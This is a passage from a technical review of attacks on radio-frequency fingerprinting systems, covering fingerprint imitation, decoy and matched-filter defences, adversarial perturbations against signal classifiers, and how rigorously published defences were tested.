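The main added distortion was a carrier frequency offset of about 870 hertz. The classifier used 220 samples, about 37 microseconds of signal, over which the offset rotates the phase by 11.5 degrees. An uncorrected imitation would therefore differ noticeably from the original, but the offset is steady enough for an attacker to measure and remove.

Three features of the experiment made the attacker's task easier. The attacker and the victim both used B210s as receivers, which probably distorted signals in much the same way. The boards warmed up for six minutes before each two-minute recording, which left little time for their fingerprints to drift. The victim's classifier also had to assign every signal to one of the enrolled devices.

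An example with one feature shows why the missing option to reject matters. Suppose the trusted devices' signals are centred 6 standard deviations apart, and an attacker's imitations of one device are centred 2 standard deviations away from that device's centre. A classifier that picks the nearest device would attribute 84% of the imitations to the target. A gate that accepts only signals within 1.64 standard deviations of the target's centre would accept 36% of them, while rejecting 10% of the target's genuine signals. The published success rates therefore don't measure how well the attack would work against the two-stage arrangement.

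The attack was also less successful with more enrolled devices. With 31, it succeeded 39.6% to 50.3% of the time, depending on the version. The same example can explain this. If the devices were only 3 standard deviations apart, the classifier would attribute just 31% of the imitations to the target, but it would also identify only 87% of the trusted signals correctly. Crowding hinders the attacker because it makes the classifier less accurate on all signals, including trusted ones. An attacker that only needed to pass as any enrolled device would benefit from these errors.

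Albousayri and Hamdaoui also tested changes to the receiver. Identifying devices from a part of the message that the attacker had not studied reduced the attack's success by only 8.5% to 13.7% on average, which suggests that keeping this choice secret is a weak defence. Giving the classifier the change in phase between successive samples, instead of raw I/Q samples, made the attack least successful and let the classifier identify trusted devices most accurately in new conditions. But the attacker had trained its substitute classifier on raw samples, and an attacker that expected the phase input might do better.

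### Decoys and denoising

Two studies of WiFi devices focused more closely on defences. The first, *Assessing Adversarial Replay and Deep Learning-Driven Attacks* (Tyler, Fadul and colleagues, 2023), used eight consumer WiFi adapters as the trusted devices. The attacker had no access to the victim's classifier and tried replay, an autoencoder and a GAN, transmitting from either a USRP B210 (about $4,000) or a HackRF One (about $470).

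These attacks were much weaker than the one on Bluetooth devices. At 30 decibels, classifiers using ordinary WiFi preambles accepted at most 21.1% of an attack's signals, compared with 12.5% for guessing among eight devices. Removing the message made one classifier easier to fool. It worked on what remained after the receiver subtracted an ideal preamble, much like Merchant's error signals, and accepted 32.7% of replays from the B210.

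The main defence was a decoy, a spare radio of the same model as the attacker's. The researchers added its preambles to the training data as a ninth class for the classifier to reject. At 30 decibels, a neural network using the preamble's frequencies then rejected every attack from the B210. Decoys were less reliable in noise. At 9 decibels, a statistical classifier accepted 23.2% of the B210's replays with a decoy and 24.2% without one.

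Tyler and colleagues report that a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to recover a clean signal from a noisy one, also hindered imitation. It should help most when noise hides the remaining differences between the attacker and its target, but it could remove part of a faint fingerprint along with the noise.

Training a classifier to recognise the attacker's radio did not always protect the receiver. In a laboratory version of a coffee-shop network, the classifier trained on signals from three users and the attacker's unmodified signals. It recognised the attacker 97.7% of the time when the attacker wasn't imitating anyone. When the attacker used a GAN to imitate one of the users from the B210, recognition fell to 43.8%. For the other two users, the classifier accepted 46.5% and 49.6% of the imitations.

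The second study, by Reising and colleagues, replaced the classifier with a separate yes-or-no test for each claimed identity. The researchers used the same adapters and attacking radios at 9 decibels, with three kinds of imitation for each of eight devices, for a total of 24 attacks from each radio and 48 in all. They counted an attack as defeated if the receiver accepted no more than 10% of its signals.

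With signals scaled to equal energy and no decoy, the receiver defeated 42 of the 48 attacks. Matched filtering, which compares each part of the preamble with an ideal copy to strengthen the signal relative to the noise, raised this to 45. The receiver still accepted at least 94% of each trusted device's signals. The three successful attacks all used the cheaper HackRF to imitate the same device. The receiver accepted 22.7% of the replays, 44.4% of the autoencoder's signals and 47.2% of the GAN's signals.

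Matched filtering stopped every attack from the B210 but not every attack from the cheaper HackRF, even though the HackRF was less effective in most of the other tests. This is a reason not to rely on the price of a good radio as protection.

Another change to the features clearly failed. Reising and colleagues selected the parts of each signal that contained the most information, as measured by entropy. The receiver still accepted at least 91% of each trusted device's signals in the B210 test, but it also accepted 83.4% of a GAN's imitations of one device. Accuracy on trusted devices is therefore a poor measure of resistance to imitation.

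Decoys defeated all 24 HackRF attacks here, but three devices remained vulnerable to the B210. The researchers consider decoys impractical for real networks, presumably because a defender would not know which radio to buy. A collection of common SDRs might cover many attackers, but the SATversary detector made far more errors on an SDR model it had not been trained on.

Even a defeated attack can get a signal accepted if the attacker can keep trying. With matched filtering, the receiver rejected at least 93% of the signals in each of the 45 defeated attacks. If each signal had an independent 7% chance of being accepted, an attacker who sent ten would have about a 52% chance of getting at least one accepted. A receiver that judges a whole session would be safer than one that grants access after accepting a single message.

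### Comparing the attacks

The table lists each attacker's access to the victim's receiver and classifier. The success rates are not directly comparable because the studies used different devices, thresholds and definitions of success.

| Study | Attacker's access | How signals reached the classifier | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | None | Simulated channels | 76.2% with one antenna per radio |
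| *Penetrating RF Fingerprinting-based Authentication* | Decisions only | Simulated channels and over the air | Over 90% in favourable conditions |
| Xu and colleagues, 2022 | Partial, through an accomplice | Simulated channels | Over 90% |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | Full knowledge of the classifier | Simulated channels | Over 95% in most conditions, 0.2% in the worst |
| Deng and colleagues | Full | — | — |
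| Albousayri and Hamdaoui | None | Direct injection, cable and over the air | Over 97% by direct injection with 12 devices, lower in noisy wireless tests |
| Tyler and colleagues | None | Over the air | Up to 49.6% in the coffee-shop test |
| Reising and colleagues | None | Over the air | Up to 47.2% with matched filtering; 45 of 48 attacks defeated |

The outsiders in the last three rows provide the most realistic evidence. Their results vary widely, but the receivers also differed. The receiver in the Bluetooth study had to match every signal to an enrolled device, whereas the one used by Reising and colleagues tested each signal against the claimed identity and could reject it.

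### Can an attacker copy hardware faults?

The traditional view is that fingerprints are hard to copy because the attacker's radio adds faults of its own. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) adds that the fingerprint a receiver observes depends on both the transmitter and the receiver, which makes it difficult to reproduce or replay. However, the paper warns that neural networks introduce a new vulnerability. For example, an attack that learns from the network's decisions succeeds without copying the fingerprint.

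Albousayri and Hamdaoui argue that an attacker can estimate a target transmitter's faults, reproduce them in software and cancel most of the faults in the attacker's own transmitter. Reising and colleagues also question the assumption that fingerprints are fixed and difficult to mimic, although their results show that many simple attempts at mimicry fail.

In the equation for a received signal, y = R(h ∗ F(x)) + n, R is the distortion that the victim's receiver applies to every signal, including the attacker's. The attacker therefore needs to imitate only F(x), the trusted transmitter's distorted output. This is difficult because the attacker can observe that output only through its own receiver and a different channel, and must then send its imitation through its own imperfect transmitter.

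That difficulty seems smaller for Bluetooth than the traditional view suggests. The estimated carrier and DC offsets were similar when measured through either B210, on three frequency channels, and with or without a cable. The attacker's transmitter added few large errors, and the attacker could correct the main ones. Receivers of different models would be a harder test, because more of what the attacker measured might come from its own equipment.

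The finding may not extend to every type of signal. Bluetooth Low Energy keeps the signal's amplitude nearly constant, so an amplifier that distorts strong and weak parts differently leaves little trace. The eight properties in the Bluetooth attack do not include amplifier distortion. WiFi's OFDM signals vary greatly in amplitude, so this distortion can leave more of a fingerprint. That could be one reason the WiFi imitations were less successful, although those attacks also used simpler, general-purpose methods.

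Overall, the evidence no longer supports the assumption that an outsider cannot copy a hardware fingerprint, but it suggests that a good copy is difficult to make in some conditions, especially when the signal is weak, the attacker is moving or the receiver tests the claimed identity.

### When the defender can retrain

None of these studies let the defender retrain against the attacker's latest signals and then let the attacker respond. The victim's classifier usually stayed fixed while the attacker learned, which gave the attacker an advantage. In their 2025 paper, Xu and colleagues suggest training the classifier on spoofed signals as future work. The SATversary detector had the advantage instead, since no attacker trained against its final version.

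Merchant found that training on GAN signals helped even against a different GAN, which comes closest to showing what one round of retraining can do. In the coffee-shop test, training on the attacker's unmodified signals was not enough, which suggests that the new examples need to include imitations.

How much retraining helps the defender should depend on what the attack exploits. An attack that relies on the quirks of one classifier, like the one that learns from the classifier's decisions, could lose much of its success after retraining. The attacker would then have to collect thousands of new decisions. Retraining would help much less against an accurate copy of the fingerprint, because the classifier cannot learn a difference that the signals do not contain.

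In the one-feature example, even a perfectly retrained defender with a 10% false-alarm rate would detect only 22% of imitations centred half a standard deviation from the trusted mean, compared with 96% at 3 standard deviations. An attacker that could keep improving its copy would therefore become harder to detect, unless the receiver measured more features or combined evidence from many signals.

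Retraining also requires the defender to know which signals came from the attacker, but the defender is most likely to have labelled the most successful imitations as trusted.

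## Interference that makes the classifier err

An adversary can make a fingerprinting system attribute a trusted transmission to the wrong device by adding a weak signal to it, without imitating any device. A signal designed to do this is called an adversarial perturbation. If x is the trusted signal as the receiver records it, the adversary looks for a small δ such that the network classifies x + δ differently from x. A universal perturbation is a single δ that works on most signals, so the adversary can prepare it before the trusted device transmits.

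A perturbation can be much weaker than ordinary jamming because its effects on the network add up. Suppose a classifier's score is the sum of the 256 values in a block of 128 I/Q pairs, each multiplied by +1 or −1. A perturbation that moves every value by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 2.56. Random noise of the same size typically changes the score by only 0.16, because most of its effects cancel. The noise would need 256 times as much power to change the score by as much as the perturbation does.

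Real networks are more complicated, but tests show a similar gap. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, perturbations with a thousandth of the signal's power reduced one network's accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%, while noise of the same power had hardly any effect. The adversary in that test knew everything about the network and calculated a new perturbation for each packet, which would be very difficult during a live transmission.

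### Why the radio channel gets in the way

A researcher who attacks an image classifier can change each pixel of a stored image exactly. A radio adversary can only transmit, and its signal changes on the way. Sinha and Soysal (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs*, write the received signal as

r = x + hδ

where h is the channel from the adversary to the receiver. It changes the strength and phase of the perturbation.

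In the example with 256 values, the perturbation's effect is proportional to the cosine of the phase change. A rotation of 60 degrees halves the effect, and one of 90 degrees removes it. Beyond 90 degrees, the perturbation raises the score it was meant to lower. An adversary that did not know the phase would therefore help the classifier as often as harm it.

Poor timing also weakens an attack. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*, simulated perturbations that arrived early or late. With blocks of 128 samples, a weak perturbation misaligned by more than ten samples did about as much harm as random noise of the same power. Stronger perturbations lost less of their effect. Gaps mattered less than misalignment. With blocks of 512 samples, a perturbation missing 300 samples still did more harm than noise.

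A universal perturbation avoids part of the timing problem because it adds the same δ to every block. A delay of exactly one block therefore makes no difference, although a delay of half a block still does. These obstacles also do not always prevent an attack, since the jamming signal designed against the satellite system SatIQ worked without matching the satellite's phase.

A transmitter that perturbs its own signal avoids most of these obstacles. The perturbation leaves the same antenna as the message and passes through the same channel, so the two stay aligned. Yuan and Sahay study a transmitter that does this to prevent an eavesdropper from identifying it. The transmitter succeeded when the eavesdropper was unaware of the perturbation, but this is little evidence of whether an adversary that has to interfere from somewhere else would succeed.

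### The LoRa result

The LoRa study tested universal perturbations from an adversary that knew the victim's radio standard, but not the trusted devices or the victim's network. The victim's receiver had learned to identify ten LoRa boards. The adversary trained its own classifier on ten other LoRa devices, using a different kind of network.

The researchers also allowed for a delay before the perturbation began. A LoRa packet opens with eight identical sections, and they assumed that the adversary needed the first two to detect the packet. They then added up to a millisecond more.

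The perturbation, with about 1/63 of the signal's power, caused the receiver to misidentify 81.7% of packets. The paper's conclusion gives 80.5% for what appears to be the same test. Both figures are close to the limit of about 90% for ten devices. A strong universal perturbation tends to make every packet look as if it came from one device, and packets that really came from that device still count as correct.

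Success depended on the adversary's choice of network, ranging from 49.4% to 90.1% when the researchers tried every pairing of six networks. Time mattered much less, as perturbations calculated in late summer worked about as well four months later.

The main limitation is that the researchers added the perturbations digitally to the classifier's input instead of transmitting them. That input is the same kind of channel-cancelling frequency map as in the LoRa test with real rogues. Each column is a ratio to the one before it, so adding two signals before calculating the ratios is not the same as adding their maps afterwards. For example, suppose that at some frequency the trusted signal has strengths of 2 and then 4, a ratio of 2, and the perturbation has strengths of 1 and 1, a ratio of 1. Adding the ratios gives 3, but a receiver that picked up both signals in phase would calculate 5/3,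 or about 1.7.

An adversary would have to find a radio signal that produced the intended change after all this processing, and such a signal may not exist. The 81.7% is therefore good evidence that the classifier is fragile, but weak evidence of what an adversary could do over the air. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026), a simulated attack adds perturbations directly at the receiver's antennas. The paper similarly describes its results as a vulnerability of the receiver model "rather than a realizable over-the-air attack".

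### Using a GAN to clean the signal

Most generative defences against perturbations protect modulation recognition, in which a network identifies the type of signal, such as QPSK, instead of the transmitter. Zhang, Ma and colleagues, in *Robust Generative Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Intelligent Modulation Recognition*, combine a detector, a GAN and two classifiers:

1. The receiver splits the signal into components that vary at different speeds and amplifies the fastest one, because perturbations tend to have more power at high frequencies.
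2. The amplified signal goes through the ordinary classifier. A small detector uses the classifier's scores to estimate μ, the probability that the signal contains a perturbation.
3. The GAN's generator takes the signal as received, x, and produces a cleaned version, G(x). The receiver then adds random noise with the same power as the part that the generator removed.
4. One classifier, trained only on clean signals, processes x. The other, trained on attacked signals that the GAN has cleaned, processes the cleaned version. The receiver combines their outputs, giving weight 1 − μ to the first and μ to the second.

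If μ is 0.8 and the classifiers assign probabilities of 10% and 70% to the correct type, the combined probability is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 70% = 58%.

Unlike Roy and colleagues' generator, this one learns from pairs of clean and attacked signals. Its loss is lower when the output is close to the clean version and the discriminator scores it as real. The discriminator is used only during training.

The noise added in step 3 destroys the perturbation's pattern. In the example with 256 values, replacing the perturbation with noise of equal power would reduce the typical effect on the score from 2.56 to 0.16.

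Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested ten modulation types at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels. A perturbation with less than a quarter of the noise's power reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy by 64.91%. The test used only signals this classifier had recognised before the attack, so its accuracy presumably fell from 100% to about 35%. With the defence, the receiver recognised most of the attacked signals. Its accuracy was 10.78% higher than with ordinary adversarial training, which retrains the classifier on attacked signals, and 15.02% higher than with Gaussian smoothing, which trains it on copies with added noise.

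On clean signals, the defence was 99.63% accurate, compared with 81.61% for adversarial training and 88.71% for smoothing. Because of how the researchers selected the signals, the 99.63% means that the defence turned about one in 270 correct answers into errors, not that the system recognises 99.63% of all signals.

Detection took 2.3 milliseconds on average, compared with 1.5 for a simpler detector. The slower detector was only slightly better against the weakest perturbations, with an AUROC of 0.766 compared with 0.750. A receiver recording a million samples a second would fill a block of 128 samples in 0.128 milliseconds, so if it processed blocks one at a time, it could check only about one in 18. The GAN and the second classifier would add to the delay.

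The researchers calculated the attacks on three other networks and relied on them also working against the victim's classifier. They did not design the attacks to defeat this defence.

The method would also be risky for fingerprinting, because it could preserve the modulation but erase the evidence that identifies the transmitter. The distortion from a 5% gain mismatch in the earlier QPSK example is about 29 decibels weaker than the signal. If the generator failed to reproduce this distortion, the receiver would replace the distortion with noise. Sklar and Wunderlich's generator failed to reproduce even larger mismatches, although it had a different design and purpose.

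### Using a GAN to supply perturbations for training

Sinha and Soysal leave the signal as it is and use a GAN to improve adversarial training. Their generator turns random numbers into perturbations, which then pass through randomly chosen simulated channels. Training adjusts the generator to increase the classifier's errors after this step, so it learns to produce perturbations that still work after typical fading. Two discriminators also guide the generator, one to make the received perturbations look like ordinary noise and the other to make them resemble perturbations calculated as if there were no channel. The defender adds the resulting perturbations to the training signals and retrains the classifier.

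Training the classifier on perturbations calculated without a channel gave little protection against channel-aware ones. Training on the GAN's output greatly improved accuracy against channel-aware attacks and also against older ones. Sinha and Soysal present the accuracies only as curves and state, without giving a number, that the classifier remains accurate on clean signals. All the tests were simulations at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels.

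The attacker in this study knew the classifier and the statistics of the channel. Its generator had a different architecture from the defender's but was trained by the same method, so the defender had trained on perturbations much like those it would face. Sinha and Soysal do not report testing an attacker that retrained its generator against the improved classifier.

### Adversarial training without a GAN

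Ordinary adversarial training can also be effective, but it works best when the attack is as strong as the perturbations used in training. Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler found that a classifier trained on strong perturbations could do worse against very weak ones than a classifier with no such training. In their solution, a network first estimates the strength of any perturbation, choosing from four levels that include zero. The receiver then passes the signal to a classifier trained for that level.

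The estimator identified the correct level 72% of the time and was within one level 96.75% of the time. It misclassified 31% of clean signals as perturbed, but most of these went to the classifier for the weakest attacks, where the mistake should do the least damage.

Under the strongest perturbations, accuracy rose from about 10% to about 60%, so the "up to 50%" improvement in the paper's abstract is in percentage points. A relative increase of 50% would have raised accuracy only to about 15%.

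The method reduced accuracy on clean signals from about 80% to about 76% when the signal was strong, and reduced it further at signal-to-noise ratios between −10 and 10 decibels. It also requires the defender to train several classifiers and the estimator.

Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler compared the two-step method with two alternatives. A denoising autoencoder placed before the classifier achieved about 50% accuracy against weak perturbations but only about 10% against the strongest. Averaging six classifiers achieved nearly 50% against weak perturbations, compared with more than 60% for the two-step method.

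The defence was much weaker against an unfamiliar attack, improving accuracy by only 8% when the researchers used a different method to calculate the perturbations. Training on that method's perturbations raised accuracy to 57%.

The attacker's perfect knowledge of the defender, also claimed in the abstract, covers only the classifier before retraining. The attacker calculated its perturbations on a copy of the original network, and the defender then retrained. An attacker with a copy of the estimator and the new classifiers would be a harder test.

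### Fingerprints as images

Papangelo, Pistilli and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Image-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprinting*, tested adversarial training on a system that identifies transmitters. They connected six USRP radios, one at a time, to a seventh by cable. The system divides the I/Q plane into a grid of 224 by 224 tiles, counts how many of 100,000 samples fall in each tile, and uses the counts as the pixels of an image. Before any attack, it identified every transmitter correctly.

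The researchers then changed the pixel values by up to five. At that level, more than 79% of attacks succeeded against three of the six transmitters. The other three were much less affected. One transmitter became unrecognisable when pixel values changed by only one. Papangelo and colleagues attribute the differences to how steady each radio's samples were over time. A network that has learned to tolerate a variable radio also tolerates more interference.

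After training on perturbed images, the system correctly identified about 81% of images at the strongest perturbation level. The researchers blame the errors on the most vulnerable radio, which the system identified only 52% of the time. But if 81% is the average for all six radios, the other five averaged about 87%, so the system misidentified some of their images too.

Papangelo and colleagues also trained the system to reject images from a GAN that imitated the transmitters. It then rejected more than 99% of them, while its accuracy on genuine images fell from 100% to 98%. The same generators produced the fake images for both training and testing, so this test has the same weakness as Roy and colleagues' test.

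The perturbation test was probably too easy. The paper describes each pixel's change as a random whole number, so it is closer to noise than to a perturbation calculated to do the most harm. The attack also did not change after the defender retrained, and no radio transmitted the altered images. An adversary would have to move thousands of received samples from one tile to another. The researchers simplified this by assuming that the adversary could fully compensate for the channel.

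### Cleaning without attacked examples

Newer work replaces the GAN with a diffusion model. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, train a network to recover a clean signal from a mixture

x_t = t x + (1 − t) n

where n is random noise and t runs from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only signal). Training needs no attacked examples. In use, the receiver gives the network a signal and a value of t, and then classifies the output. A lower t makes the network treat more of its input as noise.

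The table shows the trade-off for 24 modulation types at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels. Projected gradient descent (PGD) builds a perturbation in many small steps, up to a size limit, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the classification. Both columns show accuracy under the strongest tested version of each attack.

| Value of t | Clean signals | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
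| 0.700 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.2% |
| 0.800 | 53.5% | 38.6% | 50.5% |
| 0.850 | 70.0% | 37.1% | 60.1% |
| 0.900 | 80.4% | 34.1% | 71.5% |

Liu and colleagues chose 0.850 as a compromise, but the protection substantially reduced clean accuracy, which was ten percentage points lower than at 0.900. Clean accuracy was even lower with adversarial training on PGD perturbations, at about 63.5%.

Against PGD, the denoiser's accuracy was at least 20.58% higher than adversarial training's in relative terms, or at least six percentage points. The minimum relative advantage was larger against five of the six attacks that adversarial training had not covered, but only 4.09% against the sixth. Under the strongest DeepFool attack, accuracy was 60.1% with the denoiser and 30.2% with adversarial training.

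Training the denoiser took 1.21 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 14.68 hours for adversarial training, because the defender did not have to calculate any perturbations. However, the receiver must run the denoiser on every signal, whereas adversarial training does not slow classification.

Liu and colleagues report no attack designed to defeat the denoiser, and one result suggests that such an attack would have been stronger than the ones they used. AutoAttack combines four attacks, including improved versions of PGD, and should usually do at least as much damage as PGD to the system it targets. With the denoiser at 0.850, however, accuracy was higher under AutoAttack than under PGD at every strength tested. One would expect this if the researchers calculated the perturbations on the classifier alone and PGD's happened to survive denoising better.

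### When the attacker knows the defence

Researchers in other fields test defences of this kind more severely. *PurSAMERE* (2026), a study of images, distinguishes an attacker that knows only the classifier from an adaptive one that also knows how the defence cleans its input and which random numbers it will use. By that standard, none of the radio defences above was tested against a fully adaptive attacker.

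Defences can rank differently when the attack adapts to them. *TARO* (2026) compares image classifiers under an attack that takes the defence's randomness into account. An undefended classifier was 94.8% accurate on normal images and 0% accurate under attack. The best adversarially trained classifier achieved 87.5% and 66.0%. Of two earlier methods that clean images with a generative model, one achieved 91.4% and 51.3%, and the other 85.7% and 37.3%. One cleaning method was more accurate than adversarial training on normal images, but both were less accurate under attack, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found with attacks that did not adapt. Radio signals may behave differently, but the image results are a good reason to doubt the radio rankings.

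Defences that begin with a detector need particular care because an attacker can try to defeat the detector and the classifier together. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tests such an attack on an audio system that first decides whether to clean its input. The simulated attacker includes that decision in its calculations.

The defence by Zhang, Ma and colleagues needs the same test because it depends heavily on μ. Suppose an attacker found a perturbation that fooled the ordinary classifier but kept μ at 0.1. If the ordinary classifier gave the correct type a probability of 5% and the second classifier gave it 90%, the combined probability would be only 13.5%, because the second classifier's output would have a weight of just 0.1.

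A receiver can also reject a suspicious signal without trying to recover its label, as in *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* (2025). This is useful for fingerprinting because it preserves the faint hardware distortions. It would stop an adversary from making one trusted device look like another, but it would not stop an adversary who only wants to cut a device off, because rejecting a packet blocks the device as effectively as misidentifying it.
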